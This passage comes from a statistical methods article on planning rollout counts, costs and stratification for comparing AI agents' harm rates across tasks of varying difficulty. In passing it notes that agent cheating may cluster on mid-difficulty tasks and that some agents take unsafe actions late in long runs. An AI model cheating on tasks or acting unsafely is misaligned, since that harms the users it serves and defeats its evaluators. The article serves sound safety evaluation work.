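The last two rows go beyond the 128 rollouts used to fit the distribution, and Chakma and colleagues advise against acting on them without direct measurements. The slow improvement is expected, because each extra rollout mainly helps label the shrinking group of problems still in doubt.

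To test the method, they fixed two predictions in advance and then generated 212,784 new responses. They predicted an agreement of 0.813 for 40 rollouts and measured 0.845. For 64 rollouts, they predicted 0.840 and measured 0.874. Both measurements fell within the prediction intervals, but both predictions were about 0.03 too low, an error that leads to slightly too many rollouts. On another set of mathematics problems, they predicted 0.830 and measured 0.825, though the measurement was too imprecise to pass a stricter test of equivalence they had set beforehand.

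These predictions depended on how p was distributed across problems. When Chakma and colleagues assumed that every problem had the same solve probability, chosen to give the right number of hard problems, the predicted agreement was off by 0.19 to 0.53.

Several of their other findings matter to anyone labeling tasks:

- **Pool rollouts before labeling.** With 128 rollouts per problem, a single label based on all of them gave an agreement of 0.88. Splitting them into four blocks of 32 and keeping only the problems that every block labeled hard gave 0.79. A problem with p = 0.08 belongs on the list, and the pooled count includes it about three times in four, but all four blocks include it less than a third of the time. Evaluators who run their rollouts in batches should therefore add up the successes and label each task once.
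- **Different lists may not mean different models.** At 32 rollouts, lists from separately trained copies of the model had an agreement of 0.75, but two lists from the same copy reached only 0.80. Sampling noise alone could therefore produce about 81% of the apparent disagreement between copies.
- **"Never solved" depends on the number of attempts.** An earlier study's method had excluded 218 problems because the model earned no reward on them in training. Given 128 new attempts at each, the model solved 116 of them at least once.

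These budgets come from a very small model answering mathematics problems in a single response, with one threshold at 0.1. Chakma and colleagues stress that the budgets do not carry over to other models, tasks or thresholds, but that the method of calculating them does. To apply it to agents, an evaluator needs to know how solve probabilities are distributed across agent tasks.

### How agent tasks are distributed

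Agents seem to solve many tasks either almost every time or almost never. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times on each of the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5% in all five (pass^5).

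If every task had the same solve probability of 0.344, the agent would solve 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The real figures are much closer together because solve probability varies so much between tasks.

A *beta distribution* with parameters a and b can describe this variation. Its mean is a/(a+b), and a+b controls the spread. When both parameters are below 1, the distribution is U-shaped, with most tasks near 0 or 1. Combining the beta distribution with binomial sampling gives the *beta-binomial model*, which predicts the following for DeepSWE-preview when the mean is fixed at 0.344.

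| | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| a+b = 0.6 | 52.6% | 17.9% |
| a+b = 0.7 | 54.5% | 16.5% |
| a+b = 0.8 | 56.2% | 15.2% |

Values of a+b from 0.6 to 0.8 come close to both figures, though none matches both exactly. For Devstral-2, a stronger model in the same study, a+b = 0.4 predicts 76.7% and 49.4%, compared with the observed 76.2% and 49.1%.

Results were similar for a third coding agent, described in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026). The agent used the small model Gemma 4 E4B and attempted 128 tasks eight times each, in two sessions of four runs. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10 and sometimes solved 35. A beta distribution with the observed mean solve rate of 0.195 and a+b = 0.5 predicts 84, 10 and 34.

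### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) summarizes this spread as the share of the variation in single-rollout outcomes that comes from differences between tasks rather than from chance within a task. It is 1 if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, and 0 if all tasks have the same solve probability.

If the mean solve probability is μ, single-rollout outcomes have a total variance of μ(1−μ). Under a beta distribution, the variance between tasks is μ(1−μ)/(a+b+1), so

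$$\text{ICC}=\frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

The values of a+b for DeepSWE-preview therefore correspond to an ICC of roughly 0.6.

Evaluators can also estimate the ICC without fitting a distribution. The chance that two rollouts of a randomly chosen task both succeed, pass^2, equals the average of p² across tasks, which gives

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\text{pass}^{\wedge}2-\mu^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

To estimate pass^2, they average c(c−1)/(K(K−1)) over the tasks.

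Recent data show how widely the ICC can vary. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models on simulated banking work, with eight attempts at each task. In 25 of the tasks, the agent also had to deal with a simulated colleague who supplied information, approved actions and changed instructions. The table combines results from those 25 tasks with those for the coding agents above and the three-run counts for GPT-6.2 Astra on CoworkerBench. All ICCs are calculated from published counts or rates.

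| Agent | Tasks | Mean solve rate | ICC | a+b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Banking | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Devstral-2 | Coding | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Coding | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | Coding | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Office work | 0.68 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Banking | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Banking | 0.37 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
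| Grok 4.7 | Banking | 0.37 | 0.12 | 7.7 |

The four banking rows come from the same tasks and have similar mean solve rates, but their ICCs range from 0.12 to 0.75. Sol failed 11 of the 25 tasks on every rollout and solved five on every rollout. Grok failed three on every rollout and solved the other 22 on some rollouts but not all. ICCs estimated from 25 tasks are rough, but the gap between Sol and Grok is too large to dismiss.

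The same number of rollouts would sort Sol's tasks fairly reliably but Grok's quite badly, which complicates a harm comparison. Evaluators therefore need a separate estimate for each model and cannot assume that every distribution is U-shaped like those of coding agents.

### A bias in ICC estimates

Estimates of the ICC from a few rollouts are too high unless the evaluator subtracts sampling noise. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran models 64 times per question on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tool use, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining information from several documents. With all 64 trials, the ICCs on the full GAIA set ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest, both with web search. On FRAMES, they ranged from 0.496 to 0.735.

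Mustahsan and colleagues also calculated what the ICC would have been with fewer trials. For GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, it fell steadily from 0.428 with two trials to 0.304 with 64. They concluded that for complex tasks, the ICC takes at least 32 trials to stabilize.

Most of that fall seems to come from their formula. They estimated the variance between tasks from the variance of the tasks' average scores. With K trials, those averages also contain sampling noise, equal to the variance within tasks divided by K. Writing σ_b² for the variance between tasks and σ_w² for the variance within them, the formula gives approximately

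$$\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/K}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/K+\sigma_w^2}$$

which is larger than the true ICC, σ_b²/(σ_b²+σ_w²), and falls toward it as K grows. The 64-trial result implies a true ICC of about 0.296. The middle column shows what the formula should then give with fewer trials, and the last column corrects the reported values by subtracting the noise.

| Trials | Reported ICC | Expected if the true ICC is 0.296 | Reported ICC after correction |
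|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.480 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.382 | 0.402 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.322 | 0.326 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 0.313 | 0.311 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.30 |

Omitting the subtraction would by itself produce a somewhat steeper fall than Mustahsan and colleagues reported. The same calculation predicts their two-trial ICCs to within about 0.01 for the other five combinations of model and GAIA level. They recognized that using only a few trials inflates the estimated variance between questions, but they treated running more trials as the remedy.

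The corrected ICC is 0.27 with four trials and 0.30 with 64, so a small pilot can give a usable estimate for planning a comparison. Without the correction, the ICC is inflated, which makes tasks look easier to sort than they are and can lead to too few rollouts. The pass^2 formula avoids this inflation because it uses only pairs of different rollouts.

### What the ICC implies for the number of rollouts

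Applying Chakma and colleagues' agreement formula to beta distributions gives a rough planning table for the example strata. It assumes a mean solve probability of 0.5, so the low and high strata have the same agreement.

| ICC | Stratum | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Low or high | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | Middle | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | Low or high | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
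| 0.5 | Middle | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | Low or high | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 | Middle | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

For the low and high strata, the number of rollouts needed depends heavily on the ICC. Reaching an agreement of 0.8 takes five rollouts at an ICC of 0.7, about 25 at 0.5 and roughly 125 at 0.3. A higher ICC means that more tasks have solve rates near 0 or 1, so fewer are close enough to a stratum's edge to cross it.

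The middle stratum needs more rollouts. At five rollouts, its agreement is only about 0.3 whatever the ICC, so two labelings of the same tasks would put mostly different tasks in the middle. A high ICC does not help, because it also leaves fewer tasks that truly belong there. This matters because cheating may be most widespread in the middle stratum. An evaluator interested in harm on tasks of intermediate difficulty should plan for at least 20 rollouts, and preferably 50.

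Labels can agree across repeated measurements and still be wrong. At an ICC of 0.5, 41% of the tasks in this example have a true p between 0.2 and 0.8, but five rollouts put only 23% of tasks in the middle stratum. Many of the true middle tasks are labeled low or high instead, and about 28% of the tasks labeled low do not belong there. An evaluator should therefore check the predicted share of wrong labels as well as the agreement.

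### When rollouts vary more than the binomial model predicts

The calculations so far assume that rollouts of the same task are independent and have the same p. But if a website the task relies on goes down for an evening, every rollout that evening fails. Success counts then vary more from session to session than binomial sampling predicts, which is called *overdispersion*.

Overdispersion limits what extra rollouts can achieve. Let r be the correlation between two rollouts of the same task that comes from running them in the same session. K rollouts from one session are then worth only

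$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}$$

independent ones. With r = 0.1, 20 rollouts are worth about seven, and no number of rollouts from that session is worth more than 10. Spreading the rollouts over several sessions helps more than adding to one.

Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially for agents. They fitted a model in which the chance of success depends on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Adding a beta-binomial term to allow for the extra variation markedly improved the fit on both a mathematics competition and a tool-use benchmark. The agents' ranking hardly changed, but the standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can find known security flaws in software, also found a much better fit with the extra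 term.

These results do not show that rollouts of one agent on one task are overdispersed. A statistical model with only overall ability and overall difficulty cannot represent an agent that is unusually good at a particular task. On CoworkerBench, such interactions between AI model and task were the largest source of variation. If an agent solved a "hard" task eight times out of eight, its results would look overdispersed under such a statistical model even if its p were always 0.98.

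More direct checks find little overdispersion:

- When Chakma and colleagues split each problem's rollouts into blocks, the variance between blocks was 0.985 times what binomial sampling predicts.
- Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview's total score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and Devstral-2's with one of 1.1. The beta distributions fitted above predict 1.4 and 1.2 if rollouts are independent.
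- In Nguyen's two sessions, the agent solved 103 and 97 of 512 runs, and the tasks' success counts had a correlation of 0.92. The fitted distribution predicts about 0.89 if nothing changed between sessions.

All of these come from mathematics problems or from coding tasks in controlled environments. The binomial model seems safe there, but agents that use live websites or other outside services may behave differently. Evaluators can check for this by running the pilot in two or more sessions. If a task's success counts differ between sessions by more than binomial sampling predicts, they should find the cause or spread the main rollouts over more sessions.

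### Choosing the number of rollouts

The whole procedure has four steps.

1. **Run a pilot.** Draw tasks at random from the full set, since a sample of hard tasks would give the wrong distribution. Run every model on them under the final configuration, in at least two sessions. Five to eight rollouts on each of 50 to 100 tasks should give a usable estimate of the ICC.

2. **Fit the distribution for each model.** Calculate the mean solve rate μ and the ICC from pass^2. Then a+b = 1/ICC − 1, a = μ(a+b), and b is the remainder. Check the fit by comparing the predicted and actual numbers of tasks with no successes and with only successes. If they differ by more than chance allows, use a more flexible method, such as the one Chakma and colleagues used. Fit each model separately, and refit after any further training. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on a set of mathematics problems, the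 share that it solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%.

3. **Predict the agreement.** Draw many values of p from the fitted distribution. For each, simulate two sets of K rollouts, assign a stratum from each set, and calculate the agreement for every stratum. The simulation also shows what share of the tasks in each stratum do not belong there. Repeat this for several values of K.

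4. **Choose K.** Pick the smallest value from which the agreement stays above the target. Stopping at the first value that reaches it can mislead, because agreement sometimes falls as K rises. For their cut at 0.1, Chakma and colleagues predicted 0.74 with 10 rollouts but 0.72 with 19. Use the K required by the model whose tasks are hardest to sort, and apply it to all the models.

On the 25 banking tasks, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 had a mean solve rate of 0.44 and a pass^2 of 0.296, so the ICC is (0.296 − 0.194)/0.246, or about 0.41. That makes a+b about 1.4, with a = 0.62 and b = 0.79. The fitted distribution predicts that, in eight attempts at each task, Opus would never solve about five tasks and would always solve about three. It actually never solved seven and always solved two, which is a reasonable match for so few tasks.

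The planning table suggests that 10 rollouts would give an agreement of 0.54 to 0.73 for Opus's low and high strata, and about 0.5 for the middle stratum. Reaching 0.8 in the low and high strata would take between 25 and 125 rollouts per task. Grok, with an ICC of 0.12, would probably need more.

Few evaluators can run that many rollouts on every task. They can give extra rollouts only to tasks near the edge of a stratum, or they can accept noisier strata and correct for the noise in the analysis, for instance by shrinking each task's estimated solve rate toward the model's average.

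## What the rollouts cost and where to spend them

A comparison of harm rates needs rollouts for two purposes: estimating each task's solve probability and measuring harm. Reusing the same rollouts for both can distort the result, so the budget has to cover two sets. With T tasks, M models, K rollouts per task for the strata and R for harm, the total cost is

$$C = TM(K+R)(a+e) + TMR\,g$$

For each rollout, a is the price of the model's tokens, e is the cost of running the environment, and g is the cost of checking for harm. If the models differ in price, the evaluator calculates each model's cost separately and adds the costs.

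### Prices per rollout

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), which tested nine models on nine benchmarks. The average was $1.84 per rollout, raised by a few expensive models. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used HAL's records to estimate a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent once through eight benchmarks. The paper's cost table covers seven benchmarks, whose medians total $790 for 982 tasks, or about $0.80 per rollout.

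Three other benchmarks and leaderboards give more recent prices. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what three models cost in the OpenHands harness in June 2026. For *CFAgentBench*, Srivastava (2026) ran three open-weight models five times on each of 40 construction-finance tasks, at $0.78 to $2.98 per model. The projected cost of the same work with Claude models is $12 to $57, based on list prices and assuming that Claude would use as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3.1 did. Koc and colleagues estimate costs for current models on everyday tasks.

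| Source | Tasks | Price per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Nine benchmarks, average | $1.84 |
| Ndzomga | Seven benchmarks, median agent | $0.80 |
| Shi and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | $1.43–1.87 |
| Shi and colleagues | Commit0 (writing software libraries) | $1.19–12.48 |
| Srivastava | Construction finance, open-weight models | $0.004–0.015 |
| Srivastava | Construction finance, Claude models (projected) | $0.06–0.29 |
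| Koc and colleagues | Everyday tasks, GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6 Astra | $0.014–1.10 |

The cost depends on the combination of model, harness and task. In OpenHands, one pass through GAIA cost $1,305 with Claude 5 and $122 with GPT-5.5, although Claude 5 was slightly cheaper than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-6 Astra cost $0.60 per attempt in one ShellBench harness and $1.94 in another. The pilot that estimates solve probabilities should therefore also record each model's costs.

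### The cost of a 200-task study

The table below shows only the token costs of a study of 200 tasks and two models, with five harm rollouts per task. The "strong and weak pair" is GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna at their ShellBench prices.

| K | Total rollouts | Strong and weak pair | Both models at $0.80 | Both models at $1.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,000 | $2,200 | $3,200 | $7,400 |
| 10 | 6,000 | $3,300 | $4,800 | $11,000 |
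| 40 | 18,000 | $10,000 | $14,400 | $33,100 |

At K = 40, Luna accounts for about $126 of the $10,000. With two open-weight models at 1.5 cents per rollout, the whole study would cost $270.

Grading a rollout for harm can cost more than generating it with a cheap model. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $2 per million input tokens, a judge model's single reading of a 50,000-token transcript costs about 10 cents, or seven times the price of a Luna rollout. Grading 2,000 harm rollouts this way costs $200.

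Human review is likely to cost more. When Koc and colleagues had people check a sample of their judge's verdicts on safety criteria, the reviewers confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails, so it would be unwise to count every flagged rollout as harm without checking it. At a harm rate of 15%, the study would have about 300 flagged rollouts, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take 25 hours.

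Environment time mostly affects how long the study takes. If a rollout lasts ten minutes, 18,000 rollouts take 125 days on one machine and 15 hours on 200 machines. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines for this reason.

### Many tasks or many rollouts per task

For estimating an average score, it is best to run many tasks a few times each. Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of the average as

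$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{TK}$$

where σ_b² and σ_w² are again the variances between and within tasks. With a fixed budget of TK rollouts, the second term stays the same however the evaluator divides them, while the first shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In their example, 100 tasks with four rollouts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 each. They assume that σ_b² is five times σ_w², which corresponds to an ICC of 0.83, but the reduction is still 65% at an ICC of 0.5.

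Extra rollouts of the same tasks soon add little precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where solve probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Going from one rollout per task to two cuts the variance of the average by a third, four rollouts cut it by half, and no number of rollouts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

There are two exceptions. The first applies when the evaluator cares only about the benchmark's tasks and runs all of them. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that the variance from choosing tasks then disappears. Only more rollouts can then improve the estimate.

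Repeats also help when two models attempt the same tasks, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the remaining noise usually comes more from chance variation between attempts at the same task than from the choice of tasks. Small differences still take many runs to detect. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues estimated in a power analysis that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

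Sorting tasks into strata requires the opposite allocation. An evaluator who spreads 2,000 rollouts over 400 tasks gets a good average, but with only five rollouts per task, many labels will be wrong. Using them on 50 tasks gives 40 rollouts per task and fairly reliable labels, but perhaps only ten tasks in the middle stratum. A better approach is to vary the number of rollouts per task.

### A two-stage design

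In the first stage, every task gets a few rollouts. In the second, only tasks with mixed results get more. Nguyen's coding agent, for example, had mixed results on 35 of 128 tasks after eight rollouts each. Giving each of those 35 tasks another 32 rollouts brings the total to

$$128\times 8 + 35\times 32 = 2{,}144$$

compared with 5,120 for running every task 40 times. That is a saving of 58%, or about $5,500 at $1.84 per rollout.

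The design can miss tasks that the agent rarely solves. The agent never solved 83 of the 128 tasks, but the beta distribution fitted to its results predicts that it would solve about 12 of those at least once in 32 more attempts. This barely affects the example strata, because fewer than one of the 83 tasks should have a solve probability above 0.2. It matters more if the evaluator wants a separate stratum for tasks the agent cannot solve.

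The saving also depends on the agent. The other rows below use the eight attempts per task in Rupawalla's banking benchmark.

| Agent | Tasks with mixed results after eight rollouts | Rollouts saved compared with 40 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B (coding) | 35 of 128 | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (banking) | 9 of 25 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (banking) | 16 of 25 | 29% |
| Grok 4.7 (banking) | 22 of 25 | 10% |

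The design saves the fewest rollouts on agents whose tasks are hardest to sort, and it makes more errors with some of these agents. For an agent with Opus's fitted distribution, about 7% of the tasks with no successes in eight rollouts would have a solve probability above 0.2.

Giving each unsolved task six more rollouts is a safeguard that takes little compute. After 14 failures in a row, the upper 95% bound on p is below 0.2. For Nguyen's agent, this would add 498 rollouts, and the total would still be 48% below 5,120.

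### Why stopping rules bias the solve rate

When earlier results determine how many rollouts a task gets, the observed solve rate c/K is biased. In the two-stage design, an agent attempting a task with p = 0.1 fails all eight initial rollouts 43% of the time, and the evaluator then records a rate of 0. Otherwise, the evaluator runs 32 more rollouts and records the rate over all 40. The recorded rate averages 0.066. By symmetry, it averages 0.934 for a task with p = 0.9, so the design pushes estimates toward 0 and 1.

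Other rules can bias the estimate more. If the evaluator stops at the first success and records the solve rate as one divided by the number of rollouts, the recorded rate for a task with p = 0.1 averages 0.26.

Fitting a beta-binomial model to each task's own c and K avoids most of this problem. For a given sequence of results, the likelihood is proportional to p^c(1−p)^(K−c) whatever the stopping rule, provided the rule used only results already observed. The fit must cover every task, even those that stopped after eight rollouts. The evaluator can estimate the agent's average solve rate from the first stage alone, in which every task had the same number of rollouts. Pooling all the rollouts would give tasks with mixed results five times the weight of the others.

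### Sequential tests

A sequential test checks the results after every rollout and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Suppose an evaluator wants to tell tasks with p = 0.1 from tasks with p = 0.3, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. The test tracks how many times more likely the results are under p = 0.3 than under p = 0.1. This ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 3 (0.3/0.1), and each failure multiplies it by 0.78 (0.7/0.9). If the ratio rises above 19, the task goes into the stratum above 0.2, and if it falls below 1/19, the task goes into the low stratum.

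Three successes in a row or 12 failures in a row are enough to classify a task's solve rate as above or below 0.2. A task with a solve rate of 0.1 takes about 25 rollouts on average and one with a rate of 0.3 takes about 20, compared with 41 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. Tasks close to 0.2 take longest, at roughly 35 rollouts on average and occasionally far more, so the evaluator needs to cap the number of rollouts per task. Tasks that reach the cap go into the stratum that contains their estimated solve rate. A second test at 0.8 separates the middle and high strata.

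Repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval is not a valid substitute, because checking a 95% interval at five evenly spaced points raises the chance of wrongly excluding the true value at least once from 5% to about 14%. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which evaluates game-playing agents, instead uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. The evaluator may therefore stop at any point. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, which reduces the saving.

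The same caution applies to harm rollouts, because an evaluator who keeps adding them until one model looks significantly worse will find false differences too often. *Eureka* (2026) uses confidence sequences to guard against the similar error of accepting a change after a few favorable results.

### Threshold bandits

Threshold bandit methods are rules for choosing which task gets the next rollout. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player with a limited number of pulls must work out which machines pay more than a set amount. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2016) compares the problem to an exam, in which everyone above the pass mark passes, rather than a contest for the top places.

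Its algorithm gives each task a score of

$$\sqrt{K_i}\left(\left|\frac{c_i}{K_i}-\tau\right|+\varepsilon\right)$$

where τ is the edge of the stratum and ε is the margin of error that the evaluator will tolerate. The task with the lowest score gets the next rollout. With τ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, a task with two successes in eight scores 0.28 and a task with none in eight scores 0.71, so the first task goes next. With two edges, the evaluator can use the distance to the nearer one.

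This algorithm aims to put every task on the correct side of the edge, so it can spend much of the budget on a few tasks very close to it, which are the least important to get right for a harm comparison. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) instead minimizes the expected number of misclassified tasks, which is closer to what an evaluator needs.

Both methods have mathematical guarantees, but these can't be converted into a percentage reduction in rollouts for agents. The methods should do somewhat better than the two-stage design, because they can stop running rollouts on tasks with solve rates near 0.5, whose stratum is already clear. However, they choose one rollout at a time, which leaves parallel machines idle, so evaluators would need to choose rollouts in batches. Like other rules that depend on results, they also produce biased solve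 rates.

### Ending rollouts early

Evaluators can also save money within a rollout. In one OpenHands run that Shi and colleagues describe, the agent made its only change to the source code at step 23 of 45. The change was correct, and the remaining steps did not affect the outcome.

EarlyEval tries to recognize such moments. Shi and colleagues trained two classifiers on other agents' runs of the same benchmark, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. After each step, the classifiers use features such as repeated actions, error messages and test results. If either is confident enough, the system ends the run and records the predicted outcome. The savings below are for agents not in the training data.

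| Benchmark | Confidence threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26.0% | 32.7% | 1.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.75 | 63.4% | 81.5% | 4.1 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.90 | 23.0% | 44.1% | 0.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command line), new harness | 0.85 | 17.7% | 29.2% | 2.0 points |

Input tokens fall by more than steps because agents usually resend the whole conversation at each step, which makes late steps the most expensive.

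These average errors understate the risk of putting tasks in the wrong difficulty stratum, because false successes and false failures cancel out in an average but can still distort the solve rates of individual tasks. Errors may also recur on the same task if the agent behaves similarly each time. The failure classifier is safer than the success classifier. In the TerminalBench row, 91.8% of its predictions were correct, compared with 69.0% for the success classifier. Using only the failure classifier on SWE-bench Verified at the 0.95 threshold still saved 15.4% of steps, with an average error of 0.5 points.

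Early stopping suits only the rollouts that estimate solve probability. Harm rollouts have to run to the end, because an agent can do harm after its success or failure has become predictable, and many of the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found came late in long runs. Early stopping also needs a stock of past runs on the same benchmark, which a new set of harm tasks won't have.

### Borrowing difficulty from other models

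If other agents have already attempted the tasks, their pass rates provide a first estimate of difficulty without new rollouts. Ndzomga proposes running new agents only on tasks that 30–70% of earlier attempts solved. This cut the number of tasks by 44–70% on seven benchmarks and barely changed the ranking of agents, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95.

Actual scores were harder to predict. Across the selection methods tested, the best predictions explained 90% of the variation between agents when the other agents' results were available, but only 65% when the new agent used an unfamiliar harness. Evaluators who sort tasks by solve probability need the actual values, so prediction errors matter more to them than to someone ranking agents. Task difficulty can also vary widely between models, as it did on CoworkerBench, so other models' results are a poor substitute for a model's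 own rollouts.

Other agents' solve rates are more useful for choosing which tasks to run. The middle stratum is usually the hardest to fill, and tasks that other agents solve about half the time are good candidates for it. The evaluator then measures each model's own solve probability on those tasks. Selecting tasks this way changes the mix of difficulties, so the overall harm rate no longer describes the original task set, but harm rates can still be compared within strata.

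Ndzomga recommends getting the estimates from full runs of five to ten agents before relying on the method, and closer to 15 for stable results. On SciCode, only four of 65 tasks fell in the middle band, too few for the method to work.

### How many rollouts the harm rate needs

For N independent rollouts with harm rate h, the standard error of the measured rate is √(h(1−h)/N). A harm rate of 15% is realistic for planning, since 17.1% of all ShellBench attempts failed a safety criterion. At 15%, 500 rollouts give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two models with that harm rate and 500 rollouts each has a standard error of 2.3 points, so its 95% interval extends about 4.4 points either way.

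In each stratum, an evaluator needs about 680 independent rollouts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 15% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level.

Rollouts of the same task are usually not independent, because agents cause harm much more often on some tasks than on others. With R rollouts per task, the variance of the estimated harm rate grows by a factor of 1 + (R−1)ρ, where ρ is the ICC for harm. It can differ from the ICC for solving, but the evaluator can estimate it the same way, from how often two rollouts of the same task both cause harm. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for 500 rollouts at a harm rate of 15%.

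| Tasks × rollouts per task | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 × 5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 50 × 10 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 20 × 25 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 5.8 |

With five rollouts per task and ρ = 0.3, detecting the 5-point difference takes about 1,500 rollouts across 300 tasks, instead of 680 rollouts.

An evaluator can calculate a standard error that allows for clustering by dividing the standard deviation of the per-task harm rates by the square root of the number of tasks. This works when every task has the same number of harm rollouts. Tasks can form clusters too, for example if several use the same simulated inbox. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions raised the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark from 0.44 to 1.34.

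Harm rollouts should therefore cover many tasks a few times each, even though assigning tasks to strata takes many rollouts per task. Suppose 40 of the 200 tasks in the study above fall in the middle stratum for each model, with a harm rate of 15% and ρ = 0.3. With five harm rollouts per task, each model's rate has a standard error of 3.7 points. Running 20 per task takes four times as many harm rollouts but lowers the standard error only to 3.3 points. Doubling the number of middle tasks to 80, with five rollouts each, lowers it to 2.6.

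## Measuring harm on rollouts that did not set the strata

Sorting tasks into strata by how often the agent solved them in five rollouts, then averaging harm over those same rollouts, can bias the comparison. If harm is more common in failed rollouts than in successful ones, or the reverse, chance variation in a task's solve count also shifts its harm count. The strata will then differ in harm even if the tasks do not.

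Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) call this kind of error *circular analysis*, or "double dipping", in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*. In their example, researchers sort neurons by how active they are before a treatment. After the treatment, the quiet neurons are more active and the active ones are quieter, but noise alone could produce this result.

### A slope made by chance

Suppose every task has a solve probability of 0.5, and the agent does harm in 20% of failed rollouts and never in successful ones. Every task then has a true harm rate of 10%. The evaluator runs each task five times.

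| Successes in five rollouts | Share of tasks | Harm rate in the same rollouts | Harm rate in new rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 12% | 10% |
| 3 | 31% | 8% | 10% |
| 4 | 16% | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 3% | 0% | 10% |

A task with no successes has five failed rollouts, each with a 20% chance of harm. In new rollouts, the agent solves that task half the time, and its harm rate is 10%. When the same rollouts are used to set the example strata and measure harm, the harm rate is 16.7% in the low stratum, 10% in the middle and 3.3% in the high one. The agent therefore seems five times as harmful in the low stratum as in the high one, even though all the tasks are equally hard.

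For a single task, write h_s for the harm rate in successful rollouts and h_f for the rate in failed ones. The true harm rate is

$$h = p\,h_s + (1-p)\,h_f$$

but the rollouts that set the stratum give, on average,

$$\frac{c}{K}\,h_s + \left(1-\frac{c}{K}\right)h_f$$

The error is the difference, (c/K − p)(h_s − h_f). It grows as chance moves the observed solve rate, c/K, further from the true rate, p, and as the gap in harm rates between successes and failures widens.

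In real task sets, the error from measuring harm on the same rollouts that set the strata depends on how solve probabilities vary across tasks. Suppose that GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 have the distributions fitted earlier on banking tasks, and that both agents do harm in 20% of failed rollouts and in no successful ones. Among tasks with no successes in five rollouts, the harm rate measured on those same rollouts is 20% for both. The true average for those tasks is 19.5% for Sol but 15.5% for Grok, because Grok can solve more of them than its record suggests.

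### When harm produces the pass

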